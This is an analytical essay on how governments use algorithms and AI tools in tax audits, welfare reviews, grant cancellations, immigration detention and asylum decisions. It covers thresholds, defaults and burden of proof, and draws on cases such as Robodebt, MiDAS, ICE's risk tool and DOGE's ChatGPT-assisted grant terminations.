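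The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the estimate has changed greatly. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer, one of the researchers, reported that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion and that the algorithm's audits were faster and took less manpower. An earlier version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* then put the shortfall at 89%, which a later revision reduced to 47%. World Bank staff reran the code and confirmed that it produces the current results, according to Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026). This rules out a slip in the computation but does not settle which estimation method is best.

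All these versions report that inspectors carried out fewer of the audits on the algorithm's list. The 2024 abstract adds that measurable characteristics of the selected cases do not explain this. The tax authority had given the algorithm formal control over half the programme, but inspectors kept some effective control by not carrying out some audits. This counts against the idea that whoever designs the selection model decides which cases an agency examines.

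Audits that were never conducted also make the comparison harder to interpret, because they could not detect anything. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect how inspectors treated the list rather than how good it was. Inspectors may have dropped cases they recognised as weak, preferred cases they had chosen themselves, or disliked being told whom to audit.

Another study from Senegal, *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), reached the opposite result. It found that algorithms were more accurate and fairer than officials in the property tax, and it attributes the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers. Sarr, who works at the finance ministry, was on both research teams, so the disagreement is probably not between rival groups of researchers. More likely, officials in the two settings knew different things. An inspector who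 has dealt with a firm before may have good grounds to suspect it, even if its declared figures look normal. The property tax officials apparently had no such advantage over the data.

### What an audit is meant to find

The people who build a selection model must also decide what it should select for. Research on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, shows that this choice matters a great deal. The IRS has used statistical models to help select audits since the 1970s, and keeps the details secret so that taxpayers cannot game them.

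Two natural targets are the chance that a return contains any meaningful error and the amount of unpaid tax that an audit should find. If δ is the tax a person failed to report and X is the information on the return, the first target ranks people by

Pr(δ ≥ $200 | X)

and the second by

E[δ | X]

where Pr is a probability and E an average. Take a cook with a 90% chance of having underpaid by $600 and a business owner with a 50% chance of having underpaid by $20,000. The first ranking puts the cook ahead, at 90% against 50%. The second puts the business owner ahead, at $10,000 against $540.

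Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested both targets on IRS data. They used about 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 of taxpayers the agency had picked at random. This avoids the selective labels problem that affects the bail studies, because the IRS also examined people it had no reason to suspect. They trained models on part of the data and calculated what would happen if each model selected the 0.644% of taxpayers, about 1.1 million people, whom the IRS could audit in a typical year.

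| Model and target | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that find no meaningful error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, any error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest, any error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest, amount owed | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The simple model resembles the IRS's traditional approach. A random forest is more flexible and combines many decision trees. When the random forest was used to predict whether a tax return contained any error, it was rarely wrong, but it found half as much money as the simple model. It selected mainly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. When it was used to predict the amount owed, audits shifted strongly towards people with high incomes and revenue more than tripled.

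On these estimates, the second target would also put about 262,000 people a year through an audit that found nothing, compared with about 39,000 under the first, a burden that revenue figures leave out. An agency cannot choose between the targets on statistical accuracy, because one that mainly wants to avoid bothering honest taxpayers has a reason to prefer the first, even though it finds less money.

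Black and colleagues also tried to correct the any-error model while keeping its target, but this worked much less well than changing the target. They applied a standard fairness constraint, which required that taxpayers who had underpaid be equally likely to be audited at every income level. Revenue fell from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners.

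The budget can affect who is audited as much as the target does. When the researchers chose audits by the return on each dollar the IRS spent, nearly all the audits fell on lower-income taxpayers, even with a model that predicted amounts. The IRS audits many of these people cheaply by post, whereas a wealthy person's affairs may need a specialist. Between 2010 and 2019 the agency lost 15% of the examiners who audit by post and 25–40% of those who audit in person, so whoever made those cuts helped decide whom it could audit.

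These are simulations, not a record of what the IRS did. The random audits also miss some evasion by the rich, so the gain from predicting amounts may be larger than the table shows. The simple model did not reproduce the IRS's high audit rate among low earners, which suggests that the high rate came from other policies and not from the traditional model.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) identifies one such policy. The researchers studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and tested the method on people whose race appeared in other government records. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

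Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. The main audit programme for these claimants targets credits they should not have received, rather than all the tax they owe. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others when the model predicted wrongly claimed credits, and less often when it predicted total unpaid tax.

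This is because claimants make different kinds of error. Those who owe the most unpaid tax tend to have hidden business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants appear more likely to break the rules about which children a taxpayer may claim, which leads to larger corrections to the credit. A model limited to credits therefore gives too little weight to the most expensive form of evasion. However, audits of business income cost more, so selecting returns by total unpaid tax would raise the IRS's cost per audit.

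This disparity can appear even if every auditor treats Black and white taxpayers the same. The unequal treatment occurs before an auditor opens the return, when officials choose which kind of error matters most.

### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has begun to test a model of this kind on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department checks some claims through Targeted Case Reviews. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a review may find that a person receives too much or too little, or that there may be fraud. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was testing the AI model to identify claims for review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model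 could disadvantage some claimants.

On 9 October, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures on referrals or outcomes.

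That reply and the November report can both be true, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation. The word "directly" also leaves open the possibility that a model picks the claim and a staff member reviews it, then refers it to investigators. The distinction matters less to a claimant, who has to produce documents either way. Because of this distinction, asking about fraud referrals will not reveal how often the model selects people whose claims are correct.

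Being selected for review can harm a person even if the final decision is right. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) reports on a claimant whom the department reviewed repeatedly even though it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. This is a single account, and it does not show that a model selected her claim. But it illustrates why a count of a model's errors should include reviews that find nothing wrong as well as wrong payment decisions.

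The department's earlier experience is some reason to be cautious about the benefits. In July 2025 ministers described a model for Universal Credit advances (early payments to new claimants) as the department's only machine-learning model in live use at scale, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years this model flagged about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, and directly saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 a request. The department's top civil servant said that wider improvements to its controls had prevented far more fraud.

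A fair test of the new model would also review some claims chosen at random and some chosen by staff. If 30% of the model's selections contained an error, it would do much better than random checks that found errors in 10%, but it would waste money if experienced staff already found errors in 35%. The department would need to count underpayments as well as overpayments in all three groups, because a model trained only to find overpayments could save money while leaving people who receive too little without a review.

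### Central teams and humanities grants

In the tax and welfare cases, the agency's own leaders decided how to select cases. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that the Trump administration set up in 2025, instead used AI to review work that other agencies had already completed. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to flag Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. DOGE's review of humanities grants has a fuller public record because it ended up in court.

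The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, writers and research institutions through an established review process. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), Judge Colleen McMahon called this the largest mass termination of awarded grants in the agency's history.

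DOGE officials directed a review of grants awarded under President Biden for links to subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", according to SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*. Two of them, Fox and Cavanaugh, came from the technology industry and had little government experience. They asked ChatGPT about the grants and used its answers to sort them into spreadsheets, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, a reprint of a Washington Post report. Staff also described using DEI keywords, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

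The ruling noted that DOGE staff acknowledged not having examined the grant applications, CBS News reported. This is an extreme version of the problem officials face when they have only a system's output to go on. Douglas County's caseworkers, by contrast, had the family's history and a new report in front of them when they rejected a score. The grant applications could have shown DOGE's staff that ChatGPT had misunderstood a project. The NEH's own staff could also have supplied that knowledge, but the review departed from the process in which they would normally have used it.

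On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on all their claims. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. SDNY Blog quotes her finding that DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority over the selection and termination" of the grants.

The court found that DOGE's officials made the choice in practice but had no legal right to make it, so they had effective authority without formal authority. None of the three grounds is specific to AI, and the same objections would presumably have applied if DOGE's staff had sorted the grants by hand for the same reasons. ChatGPT's main contribution was probably speed, since it let a few people sort many grants without the staff who understood them.

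The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to Reader Supported News. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, says the order covers all of the roughly 1,400 grantees because McMahon also certified the case as a class action. The grantees waited 13 months for the ruling. Much of the evidence about how DOGE chose the grants came from depositions and internal records that the plaintiffs obtained through the lawsuit, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026). A grantee with only a termination letter would have had little way to discover that a chatbot was involved.

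### HUD's plan to check every payment

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has planned a more routine form of central review. It gives out roughly $77 billion a year, and its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told a Senate committee in July 2026 that it does not know how recipients spend the money. He wants an AI tool to collect details of every payment recipients make to suppliers, along with the supporting invoice or contract. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that the department tried the tool on 10 recipients and aimed to launch it on 30 September.

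Dennis called the trial a "great success", but ten recipients are too few to show how often the tool would wrongly flag a legitimate payment across the whole programme. FedScoop contacted dozens of housing organisations and think tanks a week before the planned launch, and none had heard of the tool. It was also missing from HUD's public inventory of AI uses, although a source at the agency said an update was under way.

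Such a tool is easier to justify than DOGE's review, because invoices are direct evidence of how a recipient spent the money and a department has good reason to check them. If nobody looks at most payments now, the tool might not displace anyone who knows more. It could still move allocation authority within HUD. If the finance office decides which payments look suspicious, it will also influence which recipients the department questions, including those whose work the programme offices know better.

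Housing and technology experts told FedScoop that small recipients might lack the resources to contest the tool's errors, and that officials could use the tool for political ends. A small shelter might have to take its director away from other work to deal with a mistaken flag, while a large city could assign an accountant. Both risks depend on details that HUD had not made public, such as what makes a payment suspicious and whether a recipient keeps receiving money while it answers a query.

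## Who sets thresholds, defaults and the burden of proof

The threshold determines which of a shelter's payments a finance office queries. The default determines what happens if nobody acts, such as whether the shelter's grant continues or stops until the shelter answers the query. The burden of proof determines whether the department has to show that the shelter misspent the money or the shelter has to show that it did not, and whoever carries the burden loses if the evidence is missing.

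An official applies rules on thresholds, defaults and the burden of proof to one case at a time, but a software setting applies to every case as soon as someone changes it. The agency may record the change as routine maintenance and give no public notice. The change is still a policy decision, because it determines how many people who owe nothing the agency will inconvenience to catch one more who owes money.

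### A lower threshold in numbers

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 benefit claims and overpays 300 of them. A model scores each claim from 1 to 100, and the agency checks every claim that scores at or above a threshold. One investigator can check 200 claims a year.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Overpaid claims caught | Correct claims flagged | Investigators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 120 | 280 | 2 |
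| 70 | 1,000 | 180 | 820 | 5 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 220 | 1,780 | 10 |

With the same model, lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 catches 60 more overpaid claims and flags 540 more correct ones, or nine for each extra overpayment caught. Lowering it again to 60 catches another 40 overpaid claims and flags another 960 correct ones, or 24 for each extra overpayment caught. Whether 24 is too many depends on how a check affects the people who go through it and how much a typical overpayment costs.

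Suppose the agency lowers the threshold to 70 but keeps only two investigators. It writes to all 1,000 claimants asking for proof instead of checking their claims itself, and bills anyone who does not reply. If 30% of the 820 people with correct claims never answer, perhaps because they have moved or thrown away old payslips, 246 people get bills for money they do not owe. If the agency had kept the burden of proof, it would not have billed them for failing to reply, but it would also have recovered less from people who did owe money.

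The Institute on Governance's *Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023) reviewed eleven government systems and found that agencies had sometimes changed policies and eligibility criteria to suit labour-saving automation. In some cases, these changes disadvantaged the people affected.

### How the US immigration detention tool changed

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to hold the people it arrests while their deportation cases proceed. The law requires it to hold some of them. For the rest, its officers consider whether the person is dangerous or might disappear (flight risk). In 2012 ICE began using the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that scores both risks and recommends what to do. An officer can record disagreement with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

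*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) made the program's rules public after more than six years of requests and litigation. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, had first replied that it had no records describing them.

The program adds up points for public safety and flight risk. In the original version, a final deportation order with no appeal pending added five points to the flight-risk score, and having a lawyer subtracted one. The tool recommended release only for people who scored 4 or lower for public safety and −5 or lower for flight risk. It recommended detention, usually with the option of release on bond, for people with a high score on either scale. It left many cases in the middle to the supervisor.

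In January 2014 ICE lowered the top of the "low" band for public safety from 4 points to 3. Two recent traffic offences scored 4, so they now put a person in the medium band, which ruled out a release recommendation. In February 2015 ICE stopped counting most traffic offences. A driver with those two offences would therefore have been rated low risk in 2013, medium risk in 2014 and low risk again in 2015.

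One aim of the 2014 changes was to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool. Overrides fell from nearly 22% of cases to 7.6%, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. ICE had moved the tool's recommendations closer to what supervisors were already deciding, so the fall does not show that officials had come to trust it. Local offices were influencing the software, the reverse of the shift that Bovens and Zouridis described. *The human factor*, a study of the tool and its users, also finds that circumstances outside the algorithm affected both how ICE edited it and how officers applied it.

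In February 2015 ICE also rebuilt the flight-risk score around President Obama's new enforcement priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. A history of absconding no longer counted. Supervisors still saw the result labelled as flight risk. In the same update, ICE removed the recommendation to set a bond. That month the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) judged the tool "not effective in determining which aliens to release".

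### What officers did when the release recommendation disappeared

On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. The tool could then recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. It recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten and made referrals two-thirds less often than before. ICE called the tool a risk assessment, but the reason given for the change was openly political. The department said it wanted to align the tool with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* adds that the order called for an end to "catch and release".

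*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions made just before and just after the change. If nothing else changed that week, a sudden jump in the results must come from the software. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers rejected detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, although the tool now made many more of them. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

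Before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. In one criminal bail setting that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and over half of detention recommendations, and he knows of no setting where judges almost always follow recommendations to detain. He suggests that ICE officers may lack the independence to reject such recommendations because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. The study cannot separate the effect of the missing recommendation from the effect of ICE's simultaneous changes to the flight-risk scores.

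This is the clearest support so far for the hypothesis that changing a default alters decisions more than replacing the official does. However, ICE's leaders, not its programmers, gained authority.

Data from ICE's New York office complicate this account. Hausman, a former lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, compiled them for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit (*Declaration of David Hausman*, 2020). The table covers people the tool rated low risk on both scales. The two rows for 2017 come from subtracting his yearly totals from his totals before and after the change.

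| Period | People rated low risk | Tool recommended release | ICE released without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 (42%) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 31 (20%) |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |

The release rate had already halved by early June 2017, while the tool was still recommending release for nearly all of these people. Once ICE removed the recommendation, releases almost stopped. Hausman told the court that the change to the tool had caused the change in decisions, but on these figures it accounts for only part of the fall. The numbers are small and come from one office. *Disappearance of discretionary detention*, which also studied New York, attributes the change more directly to the officers, arguing that they manipulated the tool by detaining low-risk immigrants across the board.

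ICE was also reluctant to release people before the Trump administration. In 2015 the tool recommended release for 79 low-risk people in New York, and ICE released 29.

In 2022 and 2023, ICE released only about 3% of the 339,478 people for whom the tool recommended detention, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, which summarises a June 2024 inspector general's report. That figure overstates how often officers chose to follow the tool, because the law required ICE to hold some of these people. The inspector general sampled 266 of the releases and found that officials had not adequately justified 71% of them. But ICE asked for a written explanation only when supervisors departed from the recommendation, so a needless detention that followed the recommendation would not show up as missing paperwork.

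The inspector general also found that the office responsible for overseeing the tool had closed in January 2017 and that ICE had not reassigned its duties. When ICE removed the release recommendation five months later, no office was responsible for monitoring the effects. Use of the tool also varied widely between offices. In fiscal year 2023, the New York office completed all its required assessments, while Denver completed about a quarter.

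### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had received too much income support because they had under-reported their wages. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave wages for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided the year's wages evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person was invited to prove that the report was right. If they could not, the agency demanded the money back.

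In symbols, the alleged debt was

Σ [b(rₜ) − b(Y/26)]

where Y is the person's wages for the year, rₜ is the income reported for fortnight t, and b(x) is the benefit due to somebody who earns x in a fortnight. The sum covers the fortnights in which the person received a benefit and the average exceeded the reported income.

Suppose a student works full time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, then studies for 13 fortnights with no wages and a benefit of A$500. Under a simplified benefit rule, she would lose 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 in a fortnight. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while studying, so she was entitled to the full benefit and owes nothing. But the software averages her A$26,000 in wages over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 in each. At that income her benefit would have been A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in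 each of the 13 fortnights she studied, a debt of A$5,850.

If she had instead earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while claiming, the calculation would have given the same A$5,850, and the debt would have been real. The annual total is A$26,000 in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell an honest student from a dishonest one. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme, points out that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

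The law required the agency to satisfy itself that a person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explains that the scheme moved the burden of proof onto the claimant by treating the average as sufficient unless the person disproved it. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job that ended six years earlier. Someone who had lost those payslips was treated the same as someone who had lied, because neither could disprove the average.

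### The legal advice and the royal commission

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ. The royal commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

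By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In April 2017 he concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled his office before he reached that conclusion. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. Two months later, and five years after the first legal advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

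The royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt broke social security law, frequently produced wrong results and caused suffering to recipients and their families. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). It referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter.

That commission reported in March 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was preparing the cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the remaining four people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in early 2015. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to the investigation are not admissible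 in a criminal trial.

The government cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected on them. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in a class action settlement in 2020 and a further A$475 million in September 2025. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the royal commission's recommendations on how departments prepare budget proposals and respond to the Ombudsman.

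### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Robodebt by using software, called MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud and not just of being overpaid. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a state review of some of these cases found the system was wrong 93% of the time.

The 93% rate covers only cases in which the computer made the determination (Associated Press, 2017), not all 53,633 cases. It also does not measure how much fraud the system missed, because the review started from cases the system had flagged. Bridge Michigan puts the number of people wrongly flagged at about 40,000 and describes MiDAS as built to operate without human oversight.

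The burden of proof worked much as it did in Australia. In the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS*, claimants alleged that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts and automatically recorded fraud if nobody answered within ten days, treating the lack of a reply as evidence of intent to deceive. Many people would have had little reason to log in after they found a new job.

The state agreed to reform the system in 2017, and in 2022 it paid $20 million to settle a class action. Shared equally among 40,000 people, that would come to $500 each before legal costs. The agency awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, almost four times the settlement. In December 2023, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described the replacement as a future step.

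The agency also loosened its settings during the pandemic by removing fraud controls from MiDAS, according to an audit that Bridge Michigan reported. By the end of 2023, a crackdown on fraud had led to charges against 162 people and 90 convictions. Loosening the settings therefore also did harm, but to public finances rather than to people wrongly accused of a crime.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

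In the Netherlands, a risk model, a harsh law and officials' own practices each contributed to the harm, but accounts of the affair often don't distinguish between them. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) lists the affair among widely cited failures of algorithmic decision-making, a description that fits only part of what happened.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model, trained on past cases, to score applications, and staff manually checked the highest-scoring ones. The model did not decide how much anyone had to repay. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority later found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority.

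The law, and how the tax authority and the courts read it, determined the size of the debts. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents must pay €2,000. If the parents could prove they had paid only €1,800, a proportionate rule would have reclaimed part of the benefit. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they had to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

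Officials' own practices added to the harm. When investigators suspected a childminding agency, they stopped the benefits of all its clients, without using the model to select them. Staff also refused repayment plans to parents they had labelled fraudulent or grossly negligent, often on thin evidence. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case against the tax authority. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

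A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents, but any parent with a €200 gap in the paperwork would still have owed €10,000. SyRI, the welfare fraud detection system that a Dutch court struck down in 2020, was a separate program.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Of these systems, only the Dutch model learned from past cases. Robodebt's software did division and subtraction and then sent letters, and Michigan's system, MiDAS, applied programmed rules. The US detention tool adds up points from a table that officials wrote, and Mark and Morison class it as a simple rule-based system. Strictly speaking, Robodebt and MiDAS were not decision support, because they could produce a decision unless the claimant intervened.

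The findings about thresholds and defaults still apply to learned models. A model's score has no consequences until somebody chooses a threshold and decides what happens to the people who score above it. A learned model might have flagged fewer students by accounting for their tendency to earn most of their wages in a few months. But the people it wrongly flagged would still have received debts if the agency had treated a failure to reply as proof that they owed money.

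Changes may be harder to trace in a learned model than in a points table. Once Evans and Koulish had ICE's points table, they could see how the agency had changed its treatment of traffic offences. When an agency retrains a model on new cases, many people's scores can shift at once without anybody choosing to treat traffic offences differently. A threshold of 70 might then flag twice as many people, and a log of threshold settings would show no change.

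### Whether law and politics caused the harm

Much of the evidence supports the objection that law and political pressure caused the harm in these cases and that the software was incidental. According to a brief by DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, the royal commission found that fraud in the country's welfare system was minuscule, despite what ministers had said for years, and held politicians responsible for public attitudes to welfare recipients. In New York, releases of low-risk immigrants halved before ICE changed its tool.

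A government can also detain people on a large scale without changing a score. According to Roll Call's *Trump's immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026), the Trump administration has since July 2025 read a 1996 law as requiring detention without bond for almost every immigrant who lacks legal status, and the policy has affected tens of thousands of people. Most appeals courts that have considered the policy have found it unlawful, but two have upheld it. The Supreme Court agreed on 1 October 2026 to hear the dispute, according to the Associated Press's *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026).

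The objection fits the Dutch affair best, since the law, as the courts interpreted it, produced the ruinous debts. It fits Robodebt poorly because, although there was political pressure for savings, the law supported the claimants, and the averaging software let the agency raise debts without the evidence the law required. In the US, releases fell again when ICE changed its tool, months after the executive order that the change was meant to serve. Officers already knew what their leaders wanted, so the new recommendation must have had some effect of its own, perhaps because officers now had to disagree openly to release someone.

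Software also affected how soon anyone could object to a change in policy. Immigrants began challenging the 2025 policy in federal court within months, because the government had announced its reading of the law and had to defend it. The 2017 change to the detention tool became widely known only when Reuters reported it a year later. Even then, according to Evans and Koulish, ICE did not show the tool's results to detainees, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed ICE's decisions.

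The two cases therefore needed different remedies. A better risk model would have done little for most of the Dutch parents, who needed a change in the law or in how the courts interpreted it. Requiring the agency to prove each debt before demanding repayment would have protected Robodebt's claimants without a new law.

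## AI summaries and control of the case file in UK asylum decisions

A system that gives no score or recommendation can still influence a decision by affecting which facts the official reads, as with the one-page summary of the warehouse worker's benefit file. Control of the case file is the power to determine which parts of the record reach the decision-maker. Interviewers and typists have always had some of this power, because facts they don't ask about or write down are lost. In UK asylum cases, the designers of two language-model tools for the Home Office, the interior ministry, now have some of it too.

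A claimant qualifies as a refugee if he has a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as race, religion or political opinion. The caseworker must consider every material fact, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that three barristers wrote for Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. There is no fixed list of these facts. The date of an arrest may hardly matter in one claim, but in another it may determine whether the claimant's account of his escape is possible.

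### Omission, reframing and invention

Suppose a man tells his interviewer: "My brother spoke at an opposition rally in March. I was not there. In June two policemen stopped me on the road. They said my brother's name and beat me. I did not go to the hospital, because the police have a post inside it." A summary could distort this account in three ways.

| Error | Summary | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
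| Omission | Two policemen stopped the claimant on the road in June and beat him. | Without the brother, the beating looks like ordinary police violence and not persecution for a political opinion. |
| Reframing | The claimant alleges that police beat him over his brother's politics. He admits avoiding the hospital, claiming that police had a post there. | The main facts are all there, but "admits" and "claiming" invite the caseworker to doubt him. |
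| Invention | The claimant attended a rally with his brother in March, and police beat him for it in June. | The claim looks stronger until the caseworker finds "I was not there" in the transcript and concludes that he changed his story. |

Invented details are the easiest errors to catch in an AI summary, because a caseworker can check the transcript for, say, a rally the applicant never mentioned. An omission leaves nothing to look up, so the caseworker will find it only by reading the whole transcript or remembering the interview. A reviewer might approve a summary that reframes the applicant's account, because each statement in it has a source in the transcript.

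The barristers say that language models used for summarising can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a text, miss what a speaker implies, and do worse on cultures that English-language writing seldom describes. The research they cite dates from 2022 to 2024, so newer models may have fewer of these problems.

### The Home Office's two tools

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses a claimant's interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers typed questions about the claimant's country, such as whether gay men there face violence. It draws on the Home Office's country policy notes, which are themselves summaries of outside evidence, and on the department's replies to earlier requests for country information.

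Neither tool recommends granting or refusing a claim, but both write new text instead of just pointing to passages in the original. In the pilot, the interview summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The evaluation indicates that the policy tool's answers did include references, although the barristers assumed they did not.

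The Home Office developed the tools with the company Methods Analytics, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. The group has also reported that both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. Only some caseworkers had the tool.

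| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved on reviewing the transcript was a 32% reduction, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Of the 37 minutes saved on country research, about 12 came before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision. Caseworkers logged these times themselves, and the Home Office does not say that it assigned them to the groups at random. The caseworkers who used the tools might therefore have been faster even without them, although the two groups in the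 policy search pilot handled claims with similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum.

Technical specialists, who advise caseworkers and check their work, reviewed every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or lacking information, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The results for time and decision quality are therefore for the tool after specialists had removed its worst summaries.

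The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. The survey had only 26 usable responses, so this was about six people. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a campaign briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, presents the figure as 23% of caseworkers. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

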